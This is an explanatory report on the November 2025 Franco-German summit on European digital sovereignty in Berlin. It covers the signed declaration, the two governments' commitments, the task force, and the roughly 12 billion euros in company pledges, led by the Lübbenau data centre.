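# The Franco-German Summit on European Digital Sovereignty in Berlin, November 2025

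## What happened in Berlin on 18 November 2025

The German and French governments held the Summit on European Digital Sovereignty, a one-day conference, in Berlin on 18 November 2025. It dealt with Europe's reliance on American and Chinese companies for digital technology, and how governments and firms could reduce it. The venue was the old gasometer on the EUREF campus, a business park in the Schöneberg district. Ministers, company heads and EU officials spoke from ten in the morning, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron gave the closing speeches.

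Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state, firm or person to choose, run and control digital technology without undue reliance on outsiders. This is a working definition, because people disagree about how much reliance is undue and who counts as an outsider. Karsten Wildberger, the German digital minister, sees having a real choice as the core of it, according to *European Digital Summit*, a report on the morning session by the German technology news site heise online. In *Starting signal for a more independent Europe* (2025), the Federal Chancellery's official account of the day, the German government adds that digital sovereignty does not mean self-sufficiency.

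### From Toulon to Berlin

The plan for the summit dates from 29 August 2025, when the French and German cabinets met in Toulon for the 25th Franco-German Council of Ministers, a regular joint session. They adopted an economic agenda with 27 flagship projects, in areas including power lines, batteries and start-up finance, and the summit was project 18. The German Federal Government's *Deutsch-französische Wirtschaftsagenda* (2025), the German translation of that agenda, already gives the summit's date and lists the invitees as the European Commission, the other member states, business and other interested groups. In the agenda, the two governments also set the aim of making the summit a starting point for mobilising European investment, particularly private capital.

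Other projects on the list covered much of what the speakers would discuss in November. France and Germany promised to support strong protection for highly sensitive data in the cloud. They wanted more of their civil servants to use office software from their own state bodies, openDesk in Germany and La Suite numérique in France. They would also send the Commission a joint proposal for simplifying EU law on AI, cybersecurity and data.

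Agence Europe's *Emmanuel Macron and Friedrich Merz reject any foreign interference* reports that US President Donald Trump had just threatened jurisdictions that regulate and tax digital services with tariffs or limits on exports of American semiconductors and technology. The transatlantic trade deal of late July had not covered digital services. Merz answered in Toulon that "we are not going to accept threats", and Macron said that such sanctions would amount to coercion and require a European response. The export threat turned a long-running worry about competitiveness into one about the supply of American semiconductors and technology.

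By November the hosts had softened their tone. A senior official of the French presidency told reporters that the summit was not about "confrontation" with the United States or China, according to AFP's *Merz, Macron vow to fight for European digital 'sovereignty'* (2025). Aline Blankertz, an economist at the anti-monopoly organisation Rebalance Now, wrote the day after the summit of an "awkward silence" about American threats.

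Competition in AI added to the pressure. Six days before the summit, Thomas Jarzombek, parliamentary state secretary in Wildberger's ministry, told a Bundestag committee that the German government took the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and similar Chinese plans very seriously. He said Europe had to become faster, better and stronger, but in the same answer he warned against leaving AI wholly unregulated, according to the session's minutes (*Wortprotokollauszug der 11. Sitzung*, 2025).

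On 19 November, the day after the summit, the European Commission was due to present the Digital Omnibus, its proposal to loosen and delay parts of EU law on AI and data. heise online reported that the timing was no accident and that France and Germany had already sent the Commission their largely coordinated wishes.

### What Europe depends on, layer by layer

The word "technology" is too broad for this debate. A public office that lets an AI assistant summarise a file uses several layers of technology, often from different suppliers, and dependence works differently at each layer.

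Chips are the bottom layer. They include the processors and memory that do the computing, and the cheap components in cars and washing machines. If a maker stops deliveries, chips already installed generally keep working, but the customer can't get new ones to build or expand. Jarzombek told the committee that buyers had relied too heavily on a single manufacturer, Nexperia, for power electronics and other less advanced chips. As an example of others depending on Europe, he cited ASML, the European company that leads the world in the lithography machines factories use to print chips.

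Chips sit in data centres, large buildings full of servers with their own power supply and cooling. Europe is short of data-centre capacity. AFP cites a study by Bitkom, the German digital industry association, which put Europe's capacity at 16 gigawatts in 2024, against 48 in the United States and 38 in China. These figures count data centres by location, not ownership. Days before the summit, the German government had celebrated a €5.5 billion investment by Google in German data centres. Blankertz (2025), in *At the Sovereignty Summit, Europe Put Start-Ups on Stage*, expects a large part of that money to go on chips from Nvidia, another American company. Users of a data centre in Germany can therefore still depend on American firms for both the facility and its chips.

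Most organisations rent computing power, storage and software over a network, an arrangement known as the cloud. The largest sellers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. *Germany news*, Deutsche Welle's live report of the day, describes the field as dominated by such American companies (Hallam and Jones, 2025). Cloud customers depend on the supplier continuously because their data and programs run on its machines. The supplier can raise the price, change the terms or end the service, and moving elsewhere takes money and time. A foreign provider also answers to the authorities of its home country, which may demand data that it stores in Europe. Services can also fail. Cloudflare, an American company whose network stands between many websites and their visitors, had an outage on the day of the summit, and Macron used it as an example.

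Software, which includes operating systems, databases and word processors, is the layer users know best. They become dependent on a supplier through file formats, staff who know only one product, and updates that only the supplier can provide. Jarzombek told the committee that a large American company, which he did not name, was changing its server products almost overnight so that every option led to a single cloud. If his account is right, the company was gaining cloud customers through its strength in software, whether or not its cloud was the better offer.

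AI models are the top layer of digital infrastructure. They are programs that developers train on large amounts of data to produce text, images or computer code. Most customers use them over a network, as with other cloud services. Training and running a model requires large numbers of chips and substantial data centre capacity. Europe has its own developers, including the French company Mistral and the German company Black Forest Labs, but a customer who runs a European model on an American cloud still depends on an American supplier.

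A single number is only moderately useful for describing Europe's digital dependence. The digital ministry of the German state of Hesse (2026) writes that Europe imported 80 percent of its IT infrastructure and technology in 2025, and that outside suppliers can therefore largely set prices. A buyer can't tell from that figure which layer of technology is dangerous to depend on. In a Bitkom survey of German companies that import digital goods or services, 89 percent considered themselves dependent on these imports, including 51 percent who considered themselves strongly dependent. Only 4 percent said they could survive permanently without them. The companies were judging their own position, and the question covered imports from any foreign country, so the survey measures how exposed German companies feel and provides little information about dependence on American suppliers in particular.

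### Public procurement

Governments are among the largest customers for all of these layers, so purchasing rules came up in session after session. Public procurement is the buying of goods and services by public bodies, such as ministries, hospitals and town school departments. Because these bodies spend taxpayers' money, the law generally requires them to hold an open competition. The public body publishes what it needs, companies bid, and it chooses by criteria announced in advance, usually a mix of price and quality. For larger contracts, EU law requires it to treat bidders from all member states equally.

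Officials therefore need a legal basis to favour European suppliers, a policy the French call European preference. The Toulon agenda already contained a cautious version, under which the two governments would work towards workable and targeted preference rules in strategically important industries, including for public purchasing.

A government contract gives a young company steady income and a customer whose name reassures the next one. In the German digital ministry's *Programme* (BMDS, 2025), the organisers described procurement as "a powerful scale-up lever for startups". Merz uses the term "anchor customer" for a state that acts as a large, reliable first buyer whose orders let a supplier grow. One difficulty is the size of the market, which Jarzombek told the committee would be too small unless buyers thought of it as wholly European. Officials from both countries met separately on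 17 November at the High-Level Forum on Public Procurement, where they were to look for joint IT projects and common standards.

### The day itself

Wildberger opened the summit with Roland Lescure, the French minister for the economy, finance and digital sovereignty, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology. Wildberger said Europe had been a customer and a spectator for too long. He complained of complicated regulation and poor infrastructure and called AI a chance for a European comeback. Lescure talked instead about enforcing the EU's existing laws on large platforms and about a European preference in procurement and regulation, though he did not contradict Wildberger. The reporter for heise online took this as a sign that the two governments were less united than they looked.

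Most of the panels that followed lasted half an hour. Wildberger and Virkkunen returned to the stage to discuss the Digital Omnibus with Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI and digital affairs, and Oliver Grün, who represented smaller IT firms. Virkkunen previewed what the Commission would propose the next day. A session on start-ups came next, then a panel on cloud computing with Timotheus Höttges of Deutsche Telekom, Octave Klaba of the French provider OVHcloud, and the heads of two smaller European rivals. The last panel before lunch, on AI, included Christian Klein, the chief executive of the software company SAP, and Arthur Mensch of Mistral. Klein argued that Europe should apply AI in the industries it is already good at.

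The afternoon sessions covered the planned European digital identity wallet, software that public bodies develop openly and share, and competition law. Virkkunen also announced that the Commission was opening market investigations that could put Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under stricter competition rules. Visitors could walk through six glass pavilions in front of the gasometer, where SAP and Mistral showed AI applications and the makers of Wero presented their European payment system.

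Merz spoke at about a quarter to four, followed by Macron. Merz said Europe must go its own digital way and that this must lead to sovereignty, adding "where achievable". He did not think politicians could create it through regulation or subsidies. He thanked companies for pledging to invest more than 12 billion euros. Macron, who was blunter, said Europe refused to be a vassal, should innovate before it regulated, and should give preference to its own companies as the Americans and the Chinese do to theirs.

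heise online's *Sovereignty Summit* reports that Merz said at the leaders' press conference that evening that the state wanted to be a good customer for European providers. He said companies would have to decide for themselves but should think about who holds the "master key" to the digital products they buy. He promised "sovereign digital workplaces" for the federal administration within three years and left open whether Microsoft Office would have to be replaced. The two governments had no common position on a tax or levy on large digital platforms. Merz said his coalition was still discussing what such a levy might look like, and that the question of American reactions would come after that.

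### Who was there

The programme lists no speakers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Blankertz remarks on the absence of the large American companies because they usually dominate meetings with policymakers, but she doubts that they had no influence. Bitkom, which counts several of them among its members, gave a reception on the eve of the summit with Numeum, its French counterpart. BMDS's *Side-Events* (2025), the ministry's list of meetings around the summit, gives the number of guests as over 500. Bitkom's president also sat on the panel about the identity wallet. The reception and the panel seat show that Bitkom had access, but Blankertz offers only rumour to suggest that its American members were pressing against a move away from their services.

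Civil society groups, such as digital-rights organisations and associations for open software, had a small part in the summit. According to Blankertz, they made two short contributions at the end of the panel on shared public software, and the organisers had withdrawn another representative's invitation to that panel a week earlier. Jarzombek had told the committee beforehand that 150 invitations from the German quota had gone to civil society. The two accounts can both be true, since not everyone invited to attend was invited to speak. Jarzombek was open about the emphasis on business, arguing that solutions used only by the public sector will not reach the necessary scale. Several groups met elsewhere. The Mercator foundation, for example, held a closed discussion the evening before on digital sovereignty as a democratic task.

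The official attendance figures differ, mostly because some of them are forecasts. The organisers expected over 1,000 guests, according to BMDS's *Summit for More Digital Sovereignty Starts in Berlin* (2025), the joint press release from the day before, and the German Federal Chancellery repeated this forecast in its own account. The better figure is more than 900 participants, which France and Germany reported to the other governments two weeks later in the Council of the European Union's *Summit on European Digital Sovereignty* (2025).

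Sources differ on how many countries attended. According to the press release, digital ministers from 23 member states came in addition to the French and German ones, which would make 25 of the 27. Hallam and Jones write of delegations from 23 countries. The hosts told the Council in a note that "nearly all" member states came, "often at ministerial level", so some probably sent officials instead of a minister. Jarzombek had also announced that the president of the Commission would come, but the final programme lists Virkkunen as the Commission's most senior speaker. All 27 member states signed the summit's non-binding declaration, which a government can do without sending a minister to Berlin.

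## What the governments signed and promised

The governments made two sets of commitments in Berlin, and news reports often merge them. All 27 member states signed the Berlin declaration, a non-binding statement of principles that began as an Austrian project. France and Germany also announced a list of steps that only they backed. For example, they asked for a one-year delay to some EU rules on AI, but the declaration does not commit the other 25 governments to that request.

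### How Austria got 27 signatures

Austria raised the idea in June 2025 at a meeting of EU transport, telecommunications and energy ministers in Luxembourg, according to MLex's *Digital sovereignty declaration signed by all EU member states* (2025). Over the summer Alexander Pröll, the Austrian state secretary for digitalisation, consulted experts on what was then an Austrian charter. They included Michael Nentwich, who directs an institute for technology assessment in Vienna, according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Austrian initiative* (2025). On 12 September representatives of all the member states met Virkkunen in Vienna to work on the text, and governments also sent written contributions.

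Sources differ slightly on when the states committed themselves. Austria says in the Council of the European Union's *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (2025) that all of them adopted the text "in the run-up to" the summit. The Croatian Ministry of Justice, Public Administration and Digital Transformation says in *State Secretary Šimundža Nikolić signs the Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (2025) that everyone signed in Berlin on 18 November. Both are probably right, because the Bulgarian cabinet approved the country's accession on 13 November, so the wording must have been more or less final by then, with only the signing left for Berlin. Bulgarian National Radio, in *Bulgaria joins European digital sovereignty summit* (2025), expected the signing to take place at a separate event that Austria was organising during the summit. Merz and Macron hosted the summit, but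 the declaration was not their project, and Pröll announced from a panel that every member state had signed.

### The definition

The EU Member States' *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* defines digital sovereignty as the ability of member states "to regulate their digital infrastructure, data and technologies". The definition also includes the ability of people, businesses and institutions in Europe to act independently in the digital world, and to decide on the use and development of digital systems "without undue reliance on external actors".

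A government that can make an American cloud company obey European law has the power to regulate it, even if all its ministries run on the company's servers. The government is independent of the company only if the ministries could stop using them. In November 2025 the power to regulate was under pressure, because Trump had threatened in August to punish jurisdictions that regulate digital services.

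The signatories did not define "undue" or "external actors", and they named no country or company. Austria was blunter in its covering note to the other governments, complaining of dependence on "a few large international providers" and warning of restrictions in times of crisis.

### Principles and counterweights

Fourteen principles on subjects from satellites to media literacy follow the definition. Most of the contentious ones include a qualification that a government with the opposite view could accept. The signatories want to promote European solutions, but they say digital sovereignty should not be mistaken for protectionism. They want to reduce dependence, but they call self-sufficiency "neither realistic nor desirable". They want Europe to stay open to global partners, provided those partners share the EU's values. They don't say which countries qualify, so a government could read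 the condition as including the United States or as a reason to be cautious about it.

**Sensitive data.** In one of the firmer passages, the EU Member States write that Europe's most sensitive data should be effectively protected from undue outside interference and from the laws of countries outside Europe. They don't specify which data these are, or whether protecting them requires a European provider. The instruments they list are a system that lets authorities in different countries exchange a citizen's documents, common data spaces for sharing data within a sector, the European Digital Identity Wallet, and regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test products under a regulator's supervision. None of these is mainly a defence against a foreign court order.

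**Public procurement.** The signatories mention procurement in one sentence, under the principle on investment. After noting that public money is limited and that Europe needs more private capital, they add that the effort "can also include targeted use of public procurement" to support demand for EU suppliers and their market share. This wording makes the measure optional and excludes a general preference for EU suppliers. Even so, all 27 governments accepted in writing that public purchasing may serve to raise the market share of European firms, a purpose that goes beyond getting the best offer at the best price. They did not define an EU supplier, so it is unclear whether the Irish or German subsidiary of an American company would count.

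**Open source.** Anyone may read, change and reuse the code of open-source software, so a customer can in principle hire another firm to maintain it. The signatories think it "can play an important role", if it meets high cybersecurity standards and if "reliable proprietary technologies" complement it where appropriate. The wording is lopsided because it sets a security condition for open-source products but describes proprietary ones, whose code belongs to a single company, as already reliable.

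**Investment.** The EU Member States list eight areas that need long-term investment, including semiconductors, quantum technology, cloud and AI, but they don't rank them or promise any money. They favour common European assets in AI, data, cloud capacity and space infrastructure, but "without prejudging the negotiations on the MFF", the EU's multi-year budget, so the amounts depend on those negotiations.

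**Competitive markets.** The signatories use a stronger verb here, writing that "we must use" existing supervisory and regulatory tools on digital markets such as AI and cloud. The stated purpose is "to unlock the market positions and predatory practices". The phrase is garbled, but they presumably mean opening up markets that a few firms dominate and stopping those firms from abusing their position. They don't name a law or a company.

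In some of the remaining principles, the signatories call for investment in skills, a stronger European role in setting international technical standards, and better defences against cyberattacks and disinformation. They prefer improving existing governance structures to creating new ones, and want civil society and universities involved.

### What a non-binding declaration does

In the closing clause, the signatories call the declaration "a non-legally binding document" and a shared political commitment. It doesn't change EU law, which would normally require a proposal from the Commission and approval by the European Parliament and the member states. Procurement officials still have to follow the same rules as before. Courts can't enforce the declaration against a city that renews its American software licences, and a European cloud firm that loses a tender can't sue under it.

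The declaration's use is political. Governments that want the EU to favour European suppliers can remind the others that they all accepted procurement as a tool, while governments that oppose the idea can quote the sentence on protectionism from the same page. This balance made the 27 signatures possible.

The EU Member States set no deadline or budget for any of the principles and made no particular body responsible for carrying them out. Pröll called the signing "not the end of the process" and spoke of moving "from words to implementation", according to MLex. Nentwich welcomed the declaration and hoped for quick results. He named a European cloud service and European platforms for public debate as important next steps, neither of which the signatories had promised. Verfassungsblog's *EU's Digital Sovereignty and the Rights-Based Imperative* (2025) criticizes the declaration for giving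 too little place to fundamental rights.

### Seven fields for France and Germany

The French presidency published the results as *Summit On European Digital Sovereignty Delivers Landmark Commitments*. Digital Watch's summary, *Europe ramps up bid for digital independence*, describes seven strategic areas for action but doesn't number them. The list below treats the task force separately because its work spans several areas, and includes the deadlines, sums and responsible bodies given in published accounts.

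| Field | Deadline | Sum | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler EU digital rules | A 12-month delay for high-risk AI rules; no date for data protection | None | The Commission, then Parliament and the member states |
| Competition in digital markets | None | None | The Commission |
| Protection of sensitive data | None | None | Not named |
| Digital commons | None | None | A consortium of four states |
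| Open-source tools in public offices | None jointly; three years for a related German promise | None | Each government |
| EU Digital Identity Wallet | In Germany, gradual use by 2027 | None | In Germany, the digital ministry, with over 75 organisations |
| Frontier AI | None | None | Not named |

The sum of more than 12 billion euros that the leaders mentioned came from companies, and it is separate from these commitments.

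Two weeks later, France and Germany gave the other governments a shorter list in their note to the Council of the European Union. They left out the commons, the open-source tools and the wallet, and added the promotion of secure cloud and cybersecurity standards. The choice may reflect the audience, because EU ministers help make the laws on markets and data, whereas France and Germany can change the software in their own offices without other governments' approval.

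**Simpler rules.** The two governments asked the Commission to postpone the high-risk rules in the AI Act, the EU law that regulates AI systems by the risk they pose, for 12 months. These rules cover sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, marking school exams or deciding on loans. They depend on what a system is for, so some reports describe the request too broadly. Biometric Update's *German govt signs EUDI Wallet collaboration agreement with over 75 companies* refers simply to postponing the AI Act, and heise online ties the delay to large language models, the programs behind chatbots.

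The Commission was already considering a longer delay when France and Germany backed a postponement. In a draft leaked before the summit, it moved the start of the high-risk rules back 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027, citing the difficulty of getting the necessary standards ready. Euronews (2025) reports that Le Hénanff, the French AI minister, supported a postponement at the summit.

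They also asked the Commission to simplify the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, as part of the Digital Omnibus. Blankertz expected this to mean a "risk-based approach", in which a company's duties depend on how much harm its use of data could do. Such requests were included in a programme for independence from foreign suppliers partly because the German Federal Chancellery's understanding of digital sovereignty includes removing bureaucratic hurdles and writing practical rules that help European innovation. Macron tied simplification to the single market, saying Europe should adjust rules that keep 450 million consumers from forming one market for digital products.

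**Competition in digital markets.** According to Agence Europe, the two cabinets promised in August to help evaluate and update the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU competition law that puts special duties on the largest digital platforms. heise online reports that in a November paper on possible changes to EU law, they wanted the DMA to apply to cloud services and the Commission, which enforces it, to look at AI as well. In the paper they also complained of "predatory practices" by some cloud and AI companies, a phrase that also appears in the declaration.

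In Berlin, Virkkunen also announced three Commission market investigations into cloud computing, according to Blankertz. They were to establish whether two particular cloud services should come under the DMA and whether the law needs further provisions for the sector. The governments could welcome the investigations, but the decision belongs to the Commission. The governments' own contribution was the request concerning AI.

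**Sensitive data.** France and Germany called for higher protection standards for Europe's most sensitive data. Africa News Agency's *Berlin Digital Summit* describes these as strict standards against extraterritorial legislation, or laws that a country applies beyond its own borders. The declaration has a similar aim, but a standard is more practical than a principle because a public buyer can write it into a contract. The commitment, as reported, doesn't settle whether the American hyperscalers could meet the standards. They would fail if providers had to be entirely out of reach of foreign law, but could probably qualify if storage in Europe and strong encryption were enough.

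The governments endorsed an existing consortium with Italy and the Netherlands for digital commons, which are shared digital resources and infrastructure. The Commission had approved it on 29 October, almost three weeks before the summit, according to the Sovereign Tech Agency's *Regain digital power* (2025).

The two governments also promised to use more open-source tools in public administration, such as the German and French office packages openDesk and La Suite numérique, repeating an aim from Toulon. Merz promised sovereign workplaces in the federal administration within three years, which he presented as part of his government's existing modernisation plan. He also told journalists that parts of the Chancellery were already using openDesk. His three-year promise doesn't bind France, and it doesn't by itself require open-source software.

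The French and German governments backed the introduction of the EU Digital Identity Wallet, which is meant to let people prove their identity, show that they are old enough for a service, or present official credentials digitally. According to heise online, they intended to cooperate on developing it.

At the summit, Germany also signed a memorandum of understanding with more than 75 companies and organisations. They agreed to work together to launch the wallet as quickly as possible and get as many people as possible to use it. Bitkom initiated the memorandum. The signatories included the security technology company Giesecke+Devrient, the IT services company Sopra Steria and the federal chamber of notaries, which announced a pilot project for start-ups.

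Under the memorandum, the German digital ministry has to consider the companies' feedback and keep them informed of progress. The companies were to present their views in the third quarter of 2026 on whether the wallet was ready, including what they would need in order to use it for identification and age checks. Germany had already held a 13-month competition for prototypes and planned to make its wallet gradually usable by 2027. Early agreement with companies makes sense, because a wallet is of little use if banks and shops don't accept it. But Biometric Update mentions no budget and no penalty for a signatory that does nothing. The wallet also does less to reduce dependence than its place on the list suggests, because it gives Europeans a public way to identify themselves online while they still rely on the same cloud services and chips.

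**Frontier AI.** Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Blankertz reports that the two governments said they wanted Europe to have "a world-leading environment" in which the public and private sectors develop such models together. Africa News Agency describes the goal as a European AI model aligned with EU values, built with public and private funding, but the quoted words don't commit the governments to producing a model. A better environment could mean more computing capacity, research money or lighter rules, and a government could claim to have improved it without any European developer coming close to building a frontier model. This promise is therefore among the hardest of the seven to check, though its subject is the most ambitious.

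The governments also planned a separate partnership with Mistral and SAP, which they announced in another joint release, BMDS's *France and Germany Join Forces with Mistral AI and SAP SE* (2025). The partnership is meant to bring AI into public administration. That requires useful products for civil servants, which don't have to run on a frontier model.

### The task force

France and Germany also agreed to set up a joint task force on European digital sovereignty. Its main job was to develop a common definition of a European digital service. It was also to devise indicators of sovereignty, which buyers and governments could use to tell how independent a service is, and to work on EU rules and policy tools for strategic sectors such as cloud, AI and cybersecurity. Digital Watch and Biometric Update describe this mandate in similar terms.

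The definition matters because an official choosing between two bids needs to know which is European. The declaration's sentence on procurement refers to EU suppliers, and Merz wanted the state to become an anchor customer for European ones. But a company may have its head office in Paris, American shareholders and servers rented from Amazon. Without agreed criteria, each ministry would have to decide such a case for itself, and the losing bidder would have good reason to go to court. An indicator also allows for degrees, so a buyer could ask for more independence in a hospital's patient records than in a town's event calendar.

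The task force's members were officials from the German digital ministry, the Chancellery and the French directorate-general for enterprises, part of the economy ministry, according to BMDS. The task force could therefore write and recommend a definition, but could not make it binding on the other member states.

The group did have a deadline, the next Franco-German Council of Ministers in 2026, as Africa News Agency reports. The officials met it. Their joint paper, which contains a definition and criteria, appeared on 17 June 2026, a month before the ministers met on 17 July. In its conclusions from that meeting, the Franco-German Council of Ministers (2026) also acknowledges a report by a Task Force on Breakthrough Innovation, a separate group that dates from the Toulon meeting of 2025.

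## What the companies announced and how the 12 billion euros adds up

Merz mentioned the companies' pledges of more than 12 billion euros "without providing further details", according to AFP. The German Federal Chancellery repeats the total in its official account but gives no breakdown. The German digital ministry (BMDS) has the programme, a press release and a speech on its summit page, but no list of investments. Readers have to reconstruct the breakdown from the announcements companies made that week.

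### Eleven plus one

Two announcements add up to almost exactly 12 billion euros. On 17 November, the day before the summit, Schwarz Digits broke ground on a data centre in Lübbenau, Brandenburg, and put the investment at 11 billion euros. Schwarz Digits is the IT division of the Schwarz Group, the German owner of the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland. On the day of the summit, the EU AI Champions Initiative, an alliance that promotes European AI, presented 18 partnerships worth about one billion euros by its own count.

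Nextcloud, a German maker of open-source office software, promised 250 million euros over five years. That could explain why the announced total was "more than" 12 billion euros, unless the initiative had already counted that sum in its billion.

The arithmetic alone is weak evidence, since many pairs of numbers add up to 12, but it is hard to reach 12 billion euros without Lübbenau. The other pledges that fit total little more than one billion, so companies would have had to promise about 11 billion more without attracting attention. The Chancellery writes that companies made their pledges during the summit, which doesn't strictly fit a ground-breaking ceremony held the day before. But the government treated the two events as connected. Wildberger called the ground-breaking a good start to a week about Europe's own technological capabilities. *Construction Underway on Huge German Data Center*,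 published by Germany's federal trade agency, GTAI, to publicise the project, also mentions the summit.

Several other sums in circulation at the time are too large to fit within the 12 billion euros. SAP (2025) put its own spending on sovereign cloud and AI at more than 20 billion euros. Google's 5.5 billion for Germany would take the total past 16 billion. If Lübbenau is in Merz's figure, he must have left both out.

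If this reconstruction is right, about 90% of the money comes from one German retailer and goes to one building site. The total includes no French project of comparable size, although the summit was Franco-German.

### The data centre in Lübbenau

The site is a former power station covering 13 hectares. According to Schwarz Digits' *Ground-breaking ceremony in Lübbenau* (2025), the project is the largest single investment in the company's history. The centre will initially be able to draw about 200 megawatts of electrical power. GTAI puts the capacity of all German data centres at 2.4 gigawatts, so Lübbenau would add roughly 8 percent.

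Schwarz Digits plans to build the centre in two phases and to finish the first, which consists of three modules, by the end of 2027. GTAI reports six buildings in total. The company's cloud service, STACKIT, will run the centre, which will be its fifth, and Schwarz Digits hopes to become the first European hyperscaler. The company intends to use only green electricity in normal operation. Solar panels on the campus will supply very little of it, since they will produce up to 520,000 kilowatt-hours a year, enough to run the centre at 200 megawatts for less than three hours. From 2028, the servers' waste heat is to warm homes through the town's district heating network.

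GTAI also writes that the centre will include 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing for AI. Schwarz Digits says only that the centre could hold up to 100,000 "in the future". The building and its power supply set that limit, and the company doesn't say that it has ordered any GPUs.

It also does not name a chip maker. The two main sellers of such GPUs, Nvidia and AMD, are both American, so the chips will very probably come from an American company. Lübbenau would then reduce dependence in data centres and cloud services, but not in chips. The German government has accepted the same limit in its own policy. In October 2026 it announced a cooperation with Nvidia to bring more AI hardware to Germany. In *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität* (Glauner, Ommer and colleagues, 2026), researchers considered the cooperation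 sensible but no substitute for European sovereignty in hardware and software.

The supermarkets make the project possible. Schwarz Digits had revenue of 2.2 billion euros in the financial year that ended in February 2026, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Milliardeninvestition*, a report by the news agency dpa. The data centre's cost equals five years of the division's revenue, but only about 6 percent of one year's revenue for the whole group, which took in 185.6 billion euros.

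Journalists toured the construction site on 18 August 2026, and a photograph in Lausitzer Rundschau's *Rechenzentrum in Lübbenau* shows the completed structural shells of two modules. Techzine's *Lidl's parent company invests 5.6 billion in new AI data center* reports that the partners in the heating project had also signed their contracts by then. With more than a year left for the third module and the interiors, the 2027 date looked plausible. But the finished shells don't show whether the owner has bought the chips, which are the most expensive part and without which the data centre has no computing power.

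### The 18 partnerships

The EU AI Champions Initiative, the source of the other billion, is a private undertaking, although its name suggests otherwise and AFP describes it as an EU initiative. Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, a managing director of the American investment firm General Catalyst, launched it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. International investors, including the American firm Blackstone, then signalled that they intended to invest up to 150 billion euros in European AI over five years, according to Valve World Expo's *EU AI Champions Initiative launched*. By November the initiative counted about 20 billion euros as mobilised.

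*Europe's technology leaders organise against "Big Tech"* (Kerkmann and Bomke, 2025), an article in the business newspaper Handelsblatt, compiles the most important company announcements. Many came from the initiative's 18 members, though the article doesn't mark which ones.

Some of the announced deals were ordinary customer relationships. Mercedes-Benz uses image-generating models from Black Forest Labs in its marketing and design. The insurer Allianz wants AI agents from the Berlin start-up Parloa to answer standard enquiries and record claims. Allianz already had 90 bots from Cognigy, a competitor of Parloa, and had reportedly just extended that contract. AFP also mentions a deal involving Siemens but does not give the partner or the purpose.

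Defence companies supplied much of the rest. The Munich defence start-up Helsing and Mistral expanded their partnership to develop models for tasks such as recognising targets and analysing sensor data. Rheinmetall and the missile maker MBDA agreed to work with Spread AI to speed up the development and approval of military equipment, using virtual copies of machines and production lines. Both were already using Spread's technology. The Finnish satellite operator Iceeye and Rheinmetall had a new joint venture to supply governments with radar images from space, a market that American services dominate. Iceeye planned to build one satellite a week from 2026.

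Neither Kerkmann and Bomke nor AFP give a price for any of these deals, so the initiative's billion cannot be checked deal by deal. It is also unclear what the initiative counted. If Allianz pays Parloa for software, Parloa gains revenue and a well-known customer, but most people would call that a purchase. The satellite venture, by contrast, needs capital to build something new. A total that mixes the two would overstate how much was invested in the usual sense.

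Nextcloud is the exception because it gave a figure for its own plans. It pledged 250 million euros over five years, or 50 million a year, for larger development teams and AI functions that don't send data to American providers. The company was already spending "tens of millions" a year on research and development, so part of the pledge, possibly a large part, continues existing spending.

### Bleu and Delos

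A sovereign cloud is a cloud service that its seller presents as protected from foreign control or foreign access to data. Sellers use the term for very different arrangements. Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of SAP, and Bleu, a joint venture of the consultancy Capgemini and the telecoms group Orange, both offer Microsoft's services from data centres run by a German or French company, so public offices can keep the programs their staff know. Kerkmann and Bomke describe Delos, which was to start service in 2026, as free from access by US authorities.

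In Berlin the two companies signed a commitment to help each other in severe crises, including military conflict and large cyberattacks. According to SAP's release, this includes working across the border to detect attacks, defend against them and make repairs afterwards. SAP told Handelsblatt that the partners would settle the practical details after signing, and that they could conceivably set up a joint situation centre or store backup copies of data with each other.

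This arrangement helps if a fire or an attack hits either Bleu or Delos. It helps much less if the problem lies with Microsoft, because both clouds depend on it. If the US government barred Microsoft from serving European customers, Bleu and Delos would stop receiving updates at the same time, and neither could supply them to the other.

SAP has a separate agreement that lets Delos use the Microsoft code it needs to keep serving its customers if foreign sanctions cut off access, according to Techzine's *SAP strengthens European digital resilience with cloud alliances*. Delos's programmers would then have to maintain very large products they did not write, and find and close new security gaps themselves. The agreement could keep ministries working for some time in a crisis, but it is uncertain how long it would work without Microsoft's engineers.

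SAP announced a third partnership in Berlin, with Capgemini, one of Bleu's parent companies. They planned to sell European organisations data migration, cloud infrastructure and AI agents together, particularly in the public sector and regulated industries. According to the release, they "will sign" a cooperation agreement, so it was not yet signed when they announced it.

### SAP, Mistral and the two governments

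SAP and Mistral appeared in two projects that are easy to confuse. One is a commercial partnership that extends their existing alliance and does not require government involvement. SAP makes Mistral's models and its chatbot, Le Chat, available on the platform that SAP's customers use to build their own applications. The two companies also develop and jointly sell AI products for particular industries, including an offer for public services that starts in Germany (SAP, 2025).

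The other project, which brought in the French and German governments, was supposed to put such products into public offices. In the joint release of November 2025, BMDS lists four pillars:

- **Administrative software.** SAP is known for enterprise resource planning (ERP), the software with which an organisation manages its budget, purchasing and staff. The partners would supply a version with built-in AI that meets the requirements of French and German authorities.
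- **Financial management.** AI would sort invoices and carry out audit checks.
- **Digital agents.** Some would help civil servants draft texts, justify budgets, simulate scenarios or check compliance with rules. Others would help citizens find out what they are entitled to and fill in forms.
- **Training and innovation.** Joint laboratories would develop the software further and train staff, and the partners would make sure that people can trace and audit what the AI systems do.

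A board under the ministers of both countries was to steer the work, and other European suppliers could join. The governments announced only their "intention" to set up the partnership. By mid-2026 the four parties were to sign a binding framework agreement on governance, scope and financing, and selected applications were to go into use between 2026 and 2030. Because the agreement was to settle who would pay and how much, the project had no budget until the parties signed it.

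When France and Germany published their joint paper in June 2026, Le Hénanff said that the first use cases from SAP and Mistral show that sovereign European AI can meet the needs of administrations and companies (BMDS, *Deutschland und Frankreich präsentieren gemeinsame Definition von digitaler Souveränität*, 2026). The release doesn't describe the cases or name an authority that uses them. According to BMDS, the applications that the two companies exhibited at the Berlin summit were for customer service and process automation, but Le Hénanff may have meant newer ones.

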